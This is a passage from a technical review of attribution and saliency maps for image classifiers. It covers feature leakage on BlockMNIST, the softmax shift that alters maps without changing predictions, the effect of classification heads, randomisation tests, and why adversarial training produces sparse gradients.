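| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | negative for $k$ below about 40% | positive |

One of the largest gaps was for an SVHN network with an adversarial training budget of 2/255, where the top 5% of values gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. Larger budgets gave larger gaps on all four datasets. The team also tried three other convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 at $k$ = 20%. With standard training, DiffROAR was roughly −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception-v3 and 1 for VGG-11. With an adversarial budget of 6/255, it was about 15 points.

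The pattern held under several changes to the procedure, including taking gradients of the loss instead of the logit, filling masked positions with random noise instead of zeros, and using different retraining settings. When the team skipped retraining, the ResNets gave the same pattern, but standard and robust fully connected networks both passed. Standard networks also didn't always fail the main test, since the SVHN network passed it.

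DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness, which is that its score measures the accuracy of retrained networks, and these may use features that the original never used. Suppose a network recognises gazelles by their horns, its gradients correctly mark the horns, and the bottom-ranked pixels show grass. A new network that sees only those bottom-ranked pixels can learn that grass usually means "gazelle", and its high accuracy then counts against a map that was right about the original network. Shah and colleagues assume that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cite earlier evidence that networks of one architecture tend to learn similar things, but they accept that this evidence isn't conclusive.

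The shape of the masks could also matter. In Shah and colleagues' ImageNet-10 examples, the top-ranked pixels of a robust network cluster on a monkey's face or the outline of a fruit. For a standard network, the images made from the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels look much alike. Part of the gap between the two networks could therefore come from how compact the masks are. Song and colleagues didn't test DiffROAR, so the size of this effect is unknown.

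### BlockMNIST

Researchers can avoid both problems if they know where the information is and can look at the map directly. Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset for this purpose from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image consists of two stacked blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square patch crossed by lines, which is the same for both classes and so carries no information about them. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

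Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. To check that the networks relied on the digit, the team set every pixel in the null block to zero, and almost no predictions changed.

The input gradient highlighted both the digit and the null block for standard networks, but only the digit for adversarially trained ones. This was true of both fully connected networks and ResNet-18. The team found the same contrast when they used the digits 2 and 4, the digits 3 and 7, and all ten digits in a ten-class version. The share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block was also much larger for the standard networks.

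Five other attribution methods also highlighted the null block when applied to standard networks: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. On the robust networks, they highlighted only the digit, except for LRP on the ResNet-18.

Occlusion does this even though deleting the whole null block hardly ever changes the prediction, because an occlusion map records changes in the score. The predicted class's logit can change a lot without falling below another class's.

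### Feature leakage

When a BlockMNIST image has the digit in the bottom half and the patch in the top half, the top half contains nothing useful, but a standard network's gradient is still large there. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because the top half contains the digit in other images. The network has to recognize a digit in either place, so it stays sensitive to digit-like changes in both. They call it feature leakage when the map of one image also highlights places that are informative only in other images.

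They tested the explanation by fixing the digit at the top of every image. Standard networks trained on these images had gradients that highlighted the digit and left the patch dark. When the team tested these networks on images with the digit at the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above chance, so the networks had not learned to read digits there. The team also ruled out a simpler explanation, that the extra brightness was left over from the random initial weights. Gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times larger.

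Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting, where an image is a row of $d$ blocks. One block in the first half, chosen at random, contains a signal whose sign gives the class, and every block also contains a little noise. They showed that, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units, there is a max-margin classifier (one that makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible) whose input gradient has the same non-zero size on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second. The map therefore excludes the blocks that never contain the signal, but it does not show which of the other blocks contains it in a given image.

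The smallest version of the proof's classifier makes the reason plain. Let each image have ten blocks of one number each, without noise. An image of class +1 might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with −1 in place of 1 for the other class. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier's score is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5,$$

which equals $2s$ whenever $s$ lies between −1 and 1. The network simply adds the first five numbers and checks the sign of the sum. This is always right, because four of the five are zero. But every term contributes equally to the slope of a sum, so the gradient is the same for $x_1$ as for $x_3$, although only $x_3$ distinguishes this image from one of the other class. When the team trained a real network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, its gradients had just this pattern.

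The theorem establishes only that one such classifier exists, for very small noise. It applies to trained networks only through an earlier result by Chizat and Bach, that training ends at a max-margin classifier if it converges. It doesn't cover deep networks or photographs.

Shah and colleagues can only conjecture why a robust version of the small network, produced by adversarial training, highlighted $x_3$ alone. They suggest that it may have separate hidden units for each position, which stay inactive until the number there is large enough. Zeros would then contribute nothing to the gradient. Such a network is also harder to fool. An attacker who can change each number by 0.25 can lower the sum of the first five from 1 to −0.25, which makes the first classifier give the wrong answer. In the conjectured network, a unit becomes active only when the number at its position is above one third,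 so the attack activates none of the wrong units and the answer stays correct.

The standard network's map correctly shows that the score rises if $x_1$ rises, but it doesn't show which pixels led to this particular answer. Shah and colleagues agree that the extra brightness seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people normally use attribution maps to find what mattered in a given image, and the brightness is misleading for that purpose. It would be useful to an attacker, because it marks places where a small change moves the score.

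### Later tests with planted features

These tests are valid only if the network uses the features the researcher planted. In ordinary photographs, a network may also use the background, such as the leaf under the butterfly. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes do not predict the shape, and the test images use different scenes from the training images, so any attribution to the background counts as an error. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce blurry maps.

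BlockMNIST limits this risk in a similar way, but standard networks trained on it were still sensitive to the uninformative part. An uninformative region can also help a network indirectly. If a semi-transparent mark covers part of a dog, a good classifier may need to detect the mark to discount it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, planted a mark of this kind. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images were partly covered by a translucent watermark, which made it a clue to the class. In the second, the watermark appeared on half the images of each animal, and in the third it appeared on none. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the clue. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on images with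 the same bias and 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second version scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

The watermark received about twice the average attribution in all three groups, though it should have been much brighter for the first group if attribution maps showed what a network had learned. Its presence in the test image explained between 45 and 67% of the variation in its relative attribution, depending on the method, while whether it had been a clue or evenly spread in training explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks. Many of the maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which involves no network.

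The networks trained without watermarks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so some attribution to the watermark was justified. But that drop can't explain why the maps look almost the same for a network that relies on the watermark and one that has learned to discount it.

Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, deconvolution, Gradient SHAP (which averages integrated-gradient attributions over several baselines) and two forms of LRP. They did not test the plain input gradient or adversarially trained networks, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the contrast Shah and colleagues found. Their result may depend partly on how some of these methods use pixel values. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, for example, favours bright pixels. When the team reversed the coding so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one form of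 LRP gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, tested robust networks on BlockMNIST. They used integrated gradients because input gradients can saturate, and measured leakage as the $\ell_2$ norm (overall size) of the attributions in the null block, which should ideally be zero. They compared networks made robust by adversarial training with PGD or FGSM (an attack that takes a single gradient step), by a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and by a new penalty of their own on the gradient of all the class scores combined, $\log\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

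| Training | Leakage | Unaltered images | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12 | 73.57 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02 | 87.48 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97 | 92.75 | 28.05 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56 | 83.46 | 21.14 |
| Combined-score penalty | 2.259 | 93.05 | 85.41 | 29.36 |

PGD training reduced leakage by 37%, which supports Shah and colleagues' finding, although much leakage remained. The input-gradient penalty made the network more robust to both attacks but reduced leakage by only 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. They attribute the penalty's smaller effect to its being applied to one class at a time, so that the network can still respond to the null block through the other classes.

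Leakage isn't measured relative to the attribution on the digit, so it changes with the scale of the logits, as the threshold measure of sparsity does, and small differences between rows mean little. Still, the two networks with penalties differed by about a third in leakage, though their robustness was fairly similar. How clean a map is on this dataset depends on how the network became robust as well as on how robust it is.

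Differences between the saliency maps of a standard and a robust network may therefore partly reflect how accurately each network's gradients identify the pixels that determined its answer. On BlockMNIST, both networks relied on the digit and were equally accurate on unaltered images, but someone who saw only their maps would probably think that the standard network was classifying by the patch and only the robust one by the digit. The extra brightness in the standard network's map did reveal a sensitivity that an attacker might exploit, but it was not evidence that the network had failed to learn the right feature.

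## Whether the map and the learned features vary together

The standard and robust networks on BlockMNIST had different weights, so their maps may have differed because the networks had learned different features. A stricter test changes one thing at a time. Such tests show that a map can change while the features stay the same, and can stay the same after the features are destroyed, so its sharpness does not reliably measure feature quality.

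### Changing the map without changing a prediction

A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens when one adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. Each exponential gains the factor $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels:

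$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_i(x).$$

The probabilities are unchanged for every image, but the input gradient of each logit is now $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a network with two classes gives an image the logits (2, 1), so the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Now suppose we add to both logits a term $g$ equal to 100 times the value of one corner pixel. If that pixel has the value 0.5, the logits become (52, 51), and the probabilities are still 0.73 and 0.27. The gradient of each logit rises by 100 at the corner pixel and stays the same everywhere else. If the image has 10,000 pixels and the original gradient was 0.01 at each of them, the Hoyer index of the map rises from 0 (entirely flat) to 0.99 (almost perfectly sparse).

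Other choices of $g$ produce other kinds of sharpness. With $g(x) = \tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$, the added gradient is $c\,x$, a scaled copy of the image. For a large enough $c$, the map of every class looks like the photograph, and its input alignment is close to 1. No prediction changes, so clean accuracy, accuracy on changed data and adversarial robustness all stay the same. The internal features don't change either, so they transfer to other tasks equally well.

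Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not shift. The demonstration covers only a few images, but adding the same value to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged for any image.

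Further training wouldn't remove the extra term, because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to that term is zero. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest that a shift could also arise without anyone tampering with the network. They distinguish this from a map that highlights a watermark because the network uses the watermark. That map correctly reveals a fault in the network, whereas the bright corner here has no bearing on the classification.

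### Maps that cancel the shift

One reply is that people should explain something other than a single logit. The difference between two logits, $f_1 - f_2$, contains $g$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its gradient is free of the shift. The same is true of the log-probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j .$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum subtracts exactly one copy of $\nabla g$. In the two-class example, the gradient for the first class is $0.27\,(\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2)$, and the 100 at the corner pixel cancels.

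In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally favour gradients taken after the softmax. They also explain that Grad-CAM, as originally described, uses logits because a very confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the image, so their gradients almost vanish. With two classes and a probability of 0.9999, the factor of 0.27 in the example becomes 0.0001. Rescaling the map's brightness would undo a uniform reduction, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that random disturbances from training can easily drown out gradients this small. Path methods such as integrated gradients are less affected because they also collect gradients from intermediate images on which the network is less certain.

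Only maps that explain one logit by itself remain exposed. These include the plain input gradient as Simonyan and colleagues defined it, the original Grad-CAM, and SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or LRP when applied to a logit. Occlusion is also exposed if it records the change in a logit rather than a probability.

Some tests of faithfulness have the same weakness. In the example with the corner pixel, setting that pixel to zero lowers both logits by 50, so the map would score very well on a deletion test that measures the fall in the logit. The map is accurate in the sense that the logit depends on the pixel, but the predicted class does not depend on it. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests always measure the probabilities or the accuracy as well.

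Taking the gradient of the loss solves only part of the problem. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapidly oscillating term to the loss can change that gradient too. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(100{,}000\,x_k)$, where $x_k$ is the value of one pixel, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope with respect to that pixel by as much as 100. Unlike the softmax shift, this alters the network's outputs slightly. Two networks can therefore make almost identical predictions and still have very different gradients.

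### Retraining only the classification head

These examples were constructed deliberately, and ordinary training may not produce anything so extreme. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, tested how much maps vary under ordinary training when the features stay fixed. They froze every weight in pretrained networks and trained only a new classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into logits. A linear head gives class $k$ the logit $w_k^T a$, where $a$ is the list of features and $w_k$ the weights for that class. Adding one fixed vector to every $w_k$ adds the same amount to every logit, so even this simple head can contain a softmax shift. The team built two heads that differ only by such a shift and make identical predictions. On their localisation test, LRP maps scored 65.7% with one head and 11.9% with the other.

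The localisation test, called the grid pointing game, places nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid. For each class, it measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. A map that spread its attribution evenly over the grid would score about 11%. For each network, the team made 500 grids from the images that the network classified correctly and most confidently. The grids therefore differed between networks, so small differences in score mean little.

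The main experiment compared two losses. Cross-entropy compares the classes with each other and ignores a shared shift. Binary cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \log \sigma(f_c) + (1-t_c)\log\big(1-\sigma(f_c)\big)\Big],$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes a logit into the range from 0 to 1. If the first class is correct and the logits are (2, 1), cross-entropy is 0.31 and binary cross-entropy is 1.44. If both logits rise by 5, cross-entropy is still 0.31, but binary cross-entropy rises to 6.00, because the network now also gives a confident yes to the wrong class. Training with binary cross-entropy therefore discourages features that raise all the logits together.

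The table gives results for linear heads on four ResNet-50 networks, with maps from LRP. One network learned its features from labelled photographs, and the other three learned theirs without labels, one each with MoCov2, BYOL and DINO. All figures are percentages, and CE and BCE stand for the two losses.

| Source of the features | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, BCE | Localisation, CE | Localisation, BCE |
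|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 75.5 | 75.6 | 9 | 32 |
| MoCov2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 70.1 | 69.3 | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 71.2 | 70.6 | 52 | 92 |

Changing the loss moved accuracy by less than one point and localisation by 18 to 40 points. For CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, localisation rose from 19% to 51%. The largest jump, from 15% to 87%, came from a B-cos network, whose layers respond more strongly to inputs that point in the same direction as their weights. This result used features learned from labelled photographs and the B-cos network's own attribution method, and accuracy went from 72.4% to 73.7%.

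The comparison between rows counts equally against choosing networks by their maps. With binary cross-entropy, DINO's features gave far better localisation than features learned from labelled photographs, but the resulting classifier was five points less accurate. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the maps depend much more on the head than on how the network learned its features. That fits their B-cos networks, where the four scores with binary cross-entropy lie between 71% and 87%, but it fits the table less well, because the scores in its last column differ by as much as 60 points.

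The improvement also depended on the attribution method. Integrated gradients and LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, localised better with binary cross-entropy for all the conventional networks. Grad-CAM and input gradients multiplied by the image showed no consistent gain on conventional networks trained without labels. Better localisation did not always bring greater sparsity. For integrated gradients on those networks, the Gini index, a measure of sparsity, was practically the same for both losses.

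LRP maps from the binary cross-entropy heads performed better when the team deleted the least important pixels first, as they should if those pixels really mattered less. Results were mixed for other attribution methods on conventional networks, so better localisation did not guarantee greater faithfulness.

Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that the softmax shift explains the difference between the losses. They trained the heads without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that would have discouraged large shifts in the cross-entropy heads. A direct check would be to subtract the average logit from every logit and compute the maps again. If the cross-entropy heads then localised as well as the heads trained with the other loss, the shift would be the cause. Otherwise, the two losses must have led the heads to use the features differently.

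The team also replaced the linear head with networks of two or three layers, again on frozen features. They tried ordinary layers and B-cos layers, which multiply each output by a power of the cosine similarity, much as sharpened cosine similarity does. With a three-layer B-cos head on DINO's features, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and localisation with integrated gradients rose from 70% to 89%. Adding layers to ordinary heads also raised accuracy, but often reduced localisation on the ImageNet grids. On COCO photographs, the share of attribution inside the objects' boxes rose with both kinds of head.

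The features were identical in every comparison, so a difference between two such maps can't be used to tell which network's features will transfer better. The difference may rightly reflect that a better head makes better use of the features, and the B-cos results are compatible with that view. Anyone who compares two networks' features by their maps should at least train both heads in the same way.

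### Maps that reflect the images

If training leaves the gradient of a logit so free, it is puzzling that the input gradients of ordinary networks show any structure at all. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier also contains a rough model of what images in each class look like. One can read $e^{f_i(x)}$, divided by a constant, as the probability density of meeting image $x$ together with class $i$. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

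$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i),$$

so the input gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of its class, according to this implicit model. A network whose implicit model resembles real images should have gradients that look like parts of real objects, even if its classification is no better.

They tested this with four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had standard training. The second added a score-matching term that brings the implicit model closer to the real images, the third added a term that pushes it away from them, and the fourth added a penalty on the size of the gradient. To judge the implicit models, they changed random images step by step to raise one class's logit, then checked whether a separate classifier recognised the results.

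| Version | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

Among these four networks, the one with the clearest input gradients was not the most accurate. Score matching and the gradient penalty gave the clearest maps, and the opposite of score matching gave the noisiest. The standard network was more accurate than both networks with clearer maps, and the network with the noisiest maps was 2.7 points more accurate than the one with score matching. Score matching gave more accurate networks at other settings, so the loss in accuracy isn't fixed.

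Another result suggests that clear maps contain much information about the images themselves. Srinivas and Fleuret used the maps of all four networks to choose unimportant pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the standard network's accuracy on the altered images. The standard network was more accurate when the pixels were chosen with maps from the score-matching or gradient-penalty networks than with its own maps. This result makes such maps useful for finding the informative parts of a photograph, but weakens the claim that a clear map describes the particular network that produced it.

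### Maps that survive randomised weights

The opposite test destroys the features and checks whether the map changes. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on learned features should become unrecognisable. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, where nothing in an image predicts its label and the network can only memorise. According to the summary in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), some attribution methods gave similar maps even after these changes.

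Guided backpropagation, which gave the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, is the best-known example. Nie and colleagues (2018) explained its behaviour by showing that it partly reconstructs the image. The core of the reason is visible in the first layer of a network with random weights. Take a patch $x$ of the image and a large number of random filters $w_k$. A filter followed by a ReLU is active only if $w_k \cdot x > 0$, which means that it resembles the patch at least a little. The gradient that reaches the patch is a weighted sum of the active filters,

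$$\sum_{k\,:\;w_k\cdot x>0} c_k\, w_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the signal that arrives from the layers above. In an ordinary gradient, the $c_k$ of a random network are as often negative as positive, so the sum looks like noise. Guided backpropagation sets every negative $c_k$ to zero. It then adds up only filters that resemble the patch, all with positive weights. Their random differences average out and their common part remains, and this common part is the patch itself. For filters drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average active filter is

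$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w \mid w\cdot x>0\,] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

The division by $\|x\|$ is one reason the reconstruction is only partial. It keeps the pattern within a patch but loses the patch's overall brightness, so a faint outline can come out as strongly as a bold one. The argument doesn't assume that the network has learned anything. A map from guided backpropagation can therefore be sharp even when the network has no useful features, so its sharpness isn't evidence of feature quality.

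The randomisation test has since become a common minimum requirement. Bacha and George chose their method of measuring the influence of training images partly because an earlier comparison found that the method passes. Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would pass, since no two of its maps would be alike. The gradient of a single logit can also change completely when the weights change and still be vulnerable to the softmax shift.

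Even a failure should be interpreted carefully when only some of the layers are random. If a researcher randomizes only the upper layers, the network still has trained detectors for edges and textures, and these still respond most strongly to the same parts of the photograph. Any method that takes those responses into account should therefore produce somewhat similar maps before and after the change. A photograph of one object on a plain background raises a similar problem, because almost any method will highlight the object, whether or not the network has been trained.

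The result of a randomisation test also depends on how one compares the maps. Suppose that randomising the model's weights changes the saliency scores from (0.5, −0.5) to (−0.5, 0.5). A researcher who plots absolute values would see two identical maps and conclude that the method's output doesn't depend on the weights, even though the signed maps are exact opposites.

A trained network can produce a well-placed saliency map even when it has learned poor features. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images. The network quickly learned to use the square as a shortcut, and it often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these errors, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. The map wasn't necessarily wrong, since it couldn't highlight a square that was absent from the test image.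 Bacha and George could see the fault only when they looked for the training images that had most influenced the answer and found sheep with red squares.

### Smoothing and patch grids

Some differences in appearance come from processing after training. The clearest example is the blurring that Song and colleagues applied to finished maps, which does not involve the network. SmoothGrad does use the network, but its settings also change how the map looks. Bacha and George drew the same map with five levels of noise, from none to 50% of the input range, and with between 1 and 100 noisy copies. They settled on values close to those that Smilkov and colleagues recommend because these usually gave readable maps.

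A map's sharpness also depends on the layer at which it is computed. Bacha and George compared maps from different layers of one ResNet-18, whose features stayed the same throughout. Moving from the pixels to deeper layers made the maps smoother, for the same reason that Grad-CAM maps look soft. At the last convolutional layer, the bright area spread beyond the object.

Vision transformers add a visible grid. A transformer of the type ViT-B/16 first cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels that don't overlap. It then turns each square $x_p$ into a list of numbers, a token, by multiplying it by the same matrix $E$. By the chain rule, the gradient within a square is

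$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = E^T\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial t_p},$$

where $t_p$ is the token. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a border belong to different tokens, so nothing in this step makes their gradients similar, and the map can jump from one square to the next. In a convolutional network, the filters' windows usually overlap, and neighbouring pixels share most of them.

Bacha and George saw this grid when they compared a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the same photographs. The transformer's maps often looked uniform within each square, which a viewer could take for a coarser understanding of the object. Unlike ordinary class maps, these maps show which parts of a training image influenced the answer to a test image, and the team judged them by eye. But the gradient passes through the same first step in both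 kinds of map, so the same jumps can occur in an ordinary input gradient. To compare a ViT-B/16 with a ResNet, one could first average both networks' maps over the same 16-pixel squares. Any difference that disappears after averaging was a difference in resolution and is no reason to prefer either network's features.

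## Why robust training should produce sparse or image-like gradients

Adversarial training changes the features a model learns, whereas smoothing, classification heads and patch grids can all change a saliency map without changing those features. Mathematics gives some reason to expect cleaner gradients from adversarial training. The argument is exact for a linear classifier, whose input gradient is its list of weights, and approximate for deep networks.

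### A classifier with two pixels

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. The largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause is the dual norm of $w$:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

The dual norm depends on how the budget measures size. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker can shift every pixel by the full amount, so the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation is parallel to $w$, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length $\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

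To reach the decision boundary, the attacker has to cancel the whole score. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_*},$$

a formula that *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves for every $\ell_p$ norm. Take an image with two pixels, $x = (3, 4)$, and no bias ($b = 0$). The table gives the distance for four weight vectors.

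| Weights | Score | Hoyer index | $\ell_\infty$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.03 | 3.57 | 5 | 6.25 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.95 | 7 |

The vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally sparse, but the one with its weight on the brighter pixel is more robust under every norm. The best gradient is sparse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a copy of the image against $\ell_2$ attacks, and flat, with equal weight on both pixels, against $\ell_1$ attacks. No other weights do better, because these reach the largest possible distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. Without a bias, the black image (0, 0) always lies on that boundary, so the distance can't exceed the norm of $x$, which is 4 for $\ell_\infty$, 5 for $\ell_2$ and 7 for $\ell_1$.

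The choice of norm also affects how classifiers compare in robustness across a whole dataset. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) plots the share of images whose predicted class an attack of each size can change, and gives an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross for $\ell_2$ attacks but not for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that, if a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, the most robust one has the smallest dual norm among those that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For the single image (3, 4), the weights with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm are (0, 0.25), and those with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm are (0.12, 0.16). A unit of weight adds the same amount to the $\ell_1$ norm on either pixel but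 raises the score by 4 on the brighter pixel and by 3 on the darker one, so the $\ell_1$ norm is smallest when all the weight is on the brighter pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm penalizes large weights disproportionately, which favors spreading the weight across both pixels. The $\ell_1$ norm is the dual of $\ell_\infty$, which is the basic reason to expect sparse gradients from $\ell_\infty$ training.

### From weights to gradients

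Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out how $\ell_\infty$ training moves the weights of a one-layer network. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a loss of the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is increasing and convex, the loss after the worst attack is

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm thus enters the training objective without anyone having put it there. Let $a_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, which measures how strongly pixel $i$ goes with the class once the pixel values are centred. If, within each class, the pixel varies independently of the others, then in one average training step its weight moves away from zero by at most

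$$\overline{g'}\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,a_i - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\overline{g'}$ is the average slope of the loss. A negative value means that the weight shrinks. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, a weak pixel with $a_i = 0.02$ loses weight even if the weight has the correct sign, whereas a pixel with $a_i = 0.1$ can gain. In ordinary training $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the weak pixel can keep its weight.

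In a one-layer network, a pixel's integrated gradient is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so sparse weights also give sparse integrated gradients. But the theorem describes a single average step, not the end of training, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. It can treat dependent pixels as a group, but then it limits only their weighted average. Chalasani and colleagues also found that adversarial training produced much sparser attributions in a deep network than penalising the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights did, so sparse weights can't be the whole explanation there.

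Similar results hold for linear regression, where the attacker can raise the prediction error from $|y - w\cdot x|$ to $|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro and Bach, 2023) proves that, with more parameters than data points and a small enough attack budget, adversarial training gives the minimum-norm solution that fits the data exactly. It also shows that adversarial training can be equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso, which penalise the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms of the weights, respectively.

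For a deep network, calculus replaces the exact formula with an approximation. Close to an image, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is nearly linear, so the worst attack of size $\varepsilon$ raises it by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_*$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues use this to show that training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images amounts, for small budgets, to minimising

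$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_* .$$

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, this is an $\ell_1$ penalty on the gradient. It does not guarantee a sparse map, because shrinking every component by the same factor also reduces the penalty but leaves the map's pattern unchanged. As in the two-pixel example, the $\ell_1$ norm favours sparsity only when something else, such as the need to classify images correctly, stops the whole gradient from shrinking.

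The overall size of the gradient matters for robustness, but rescaling a saliency map for display hides it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, in freshly initialised networks of most common designs, the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows with the square root of the number of input values. Enlarging images from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies that number by 49 and the norm by about 7, which makes the network more vulnerable to attacks of the same size per pixel.

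The penalty also applies to the gradient of the loss, while most maps show the gradient of a logit. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change cross-entropy, even under attack, so the penalty constrains only the differences between logits. It gives no direct reason to expect the map of a single logit to be sparse.

### Input alignment

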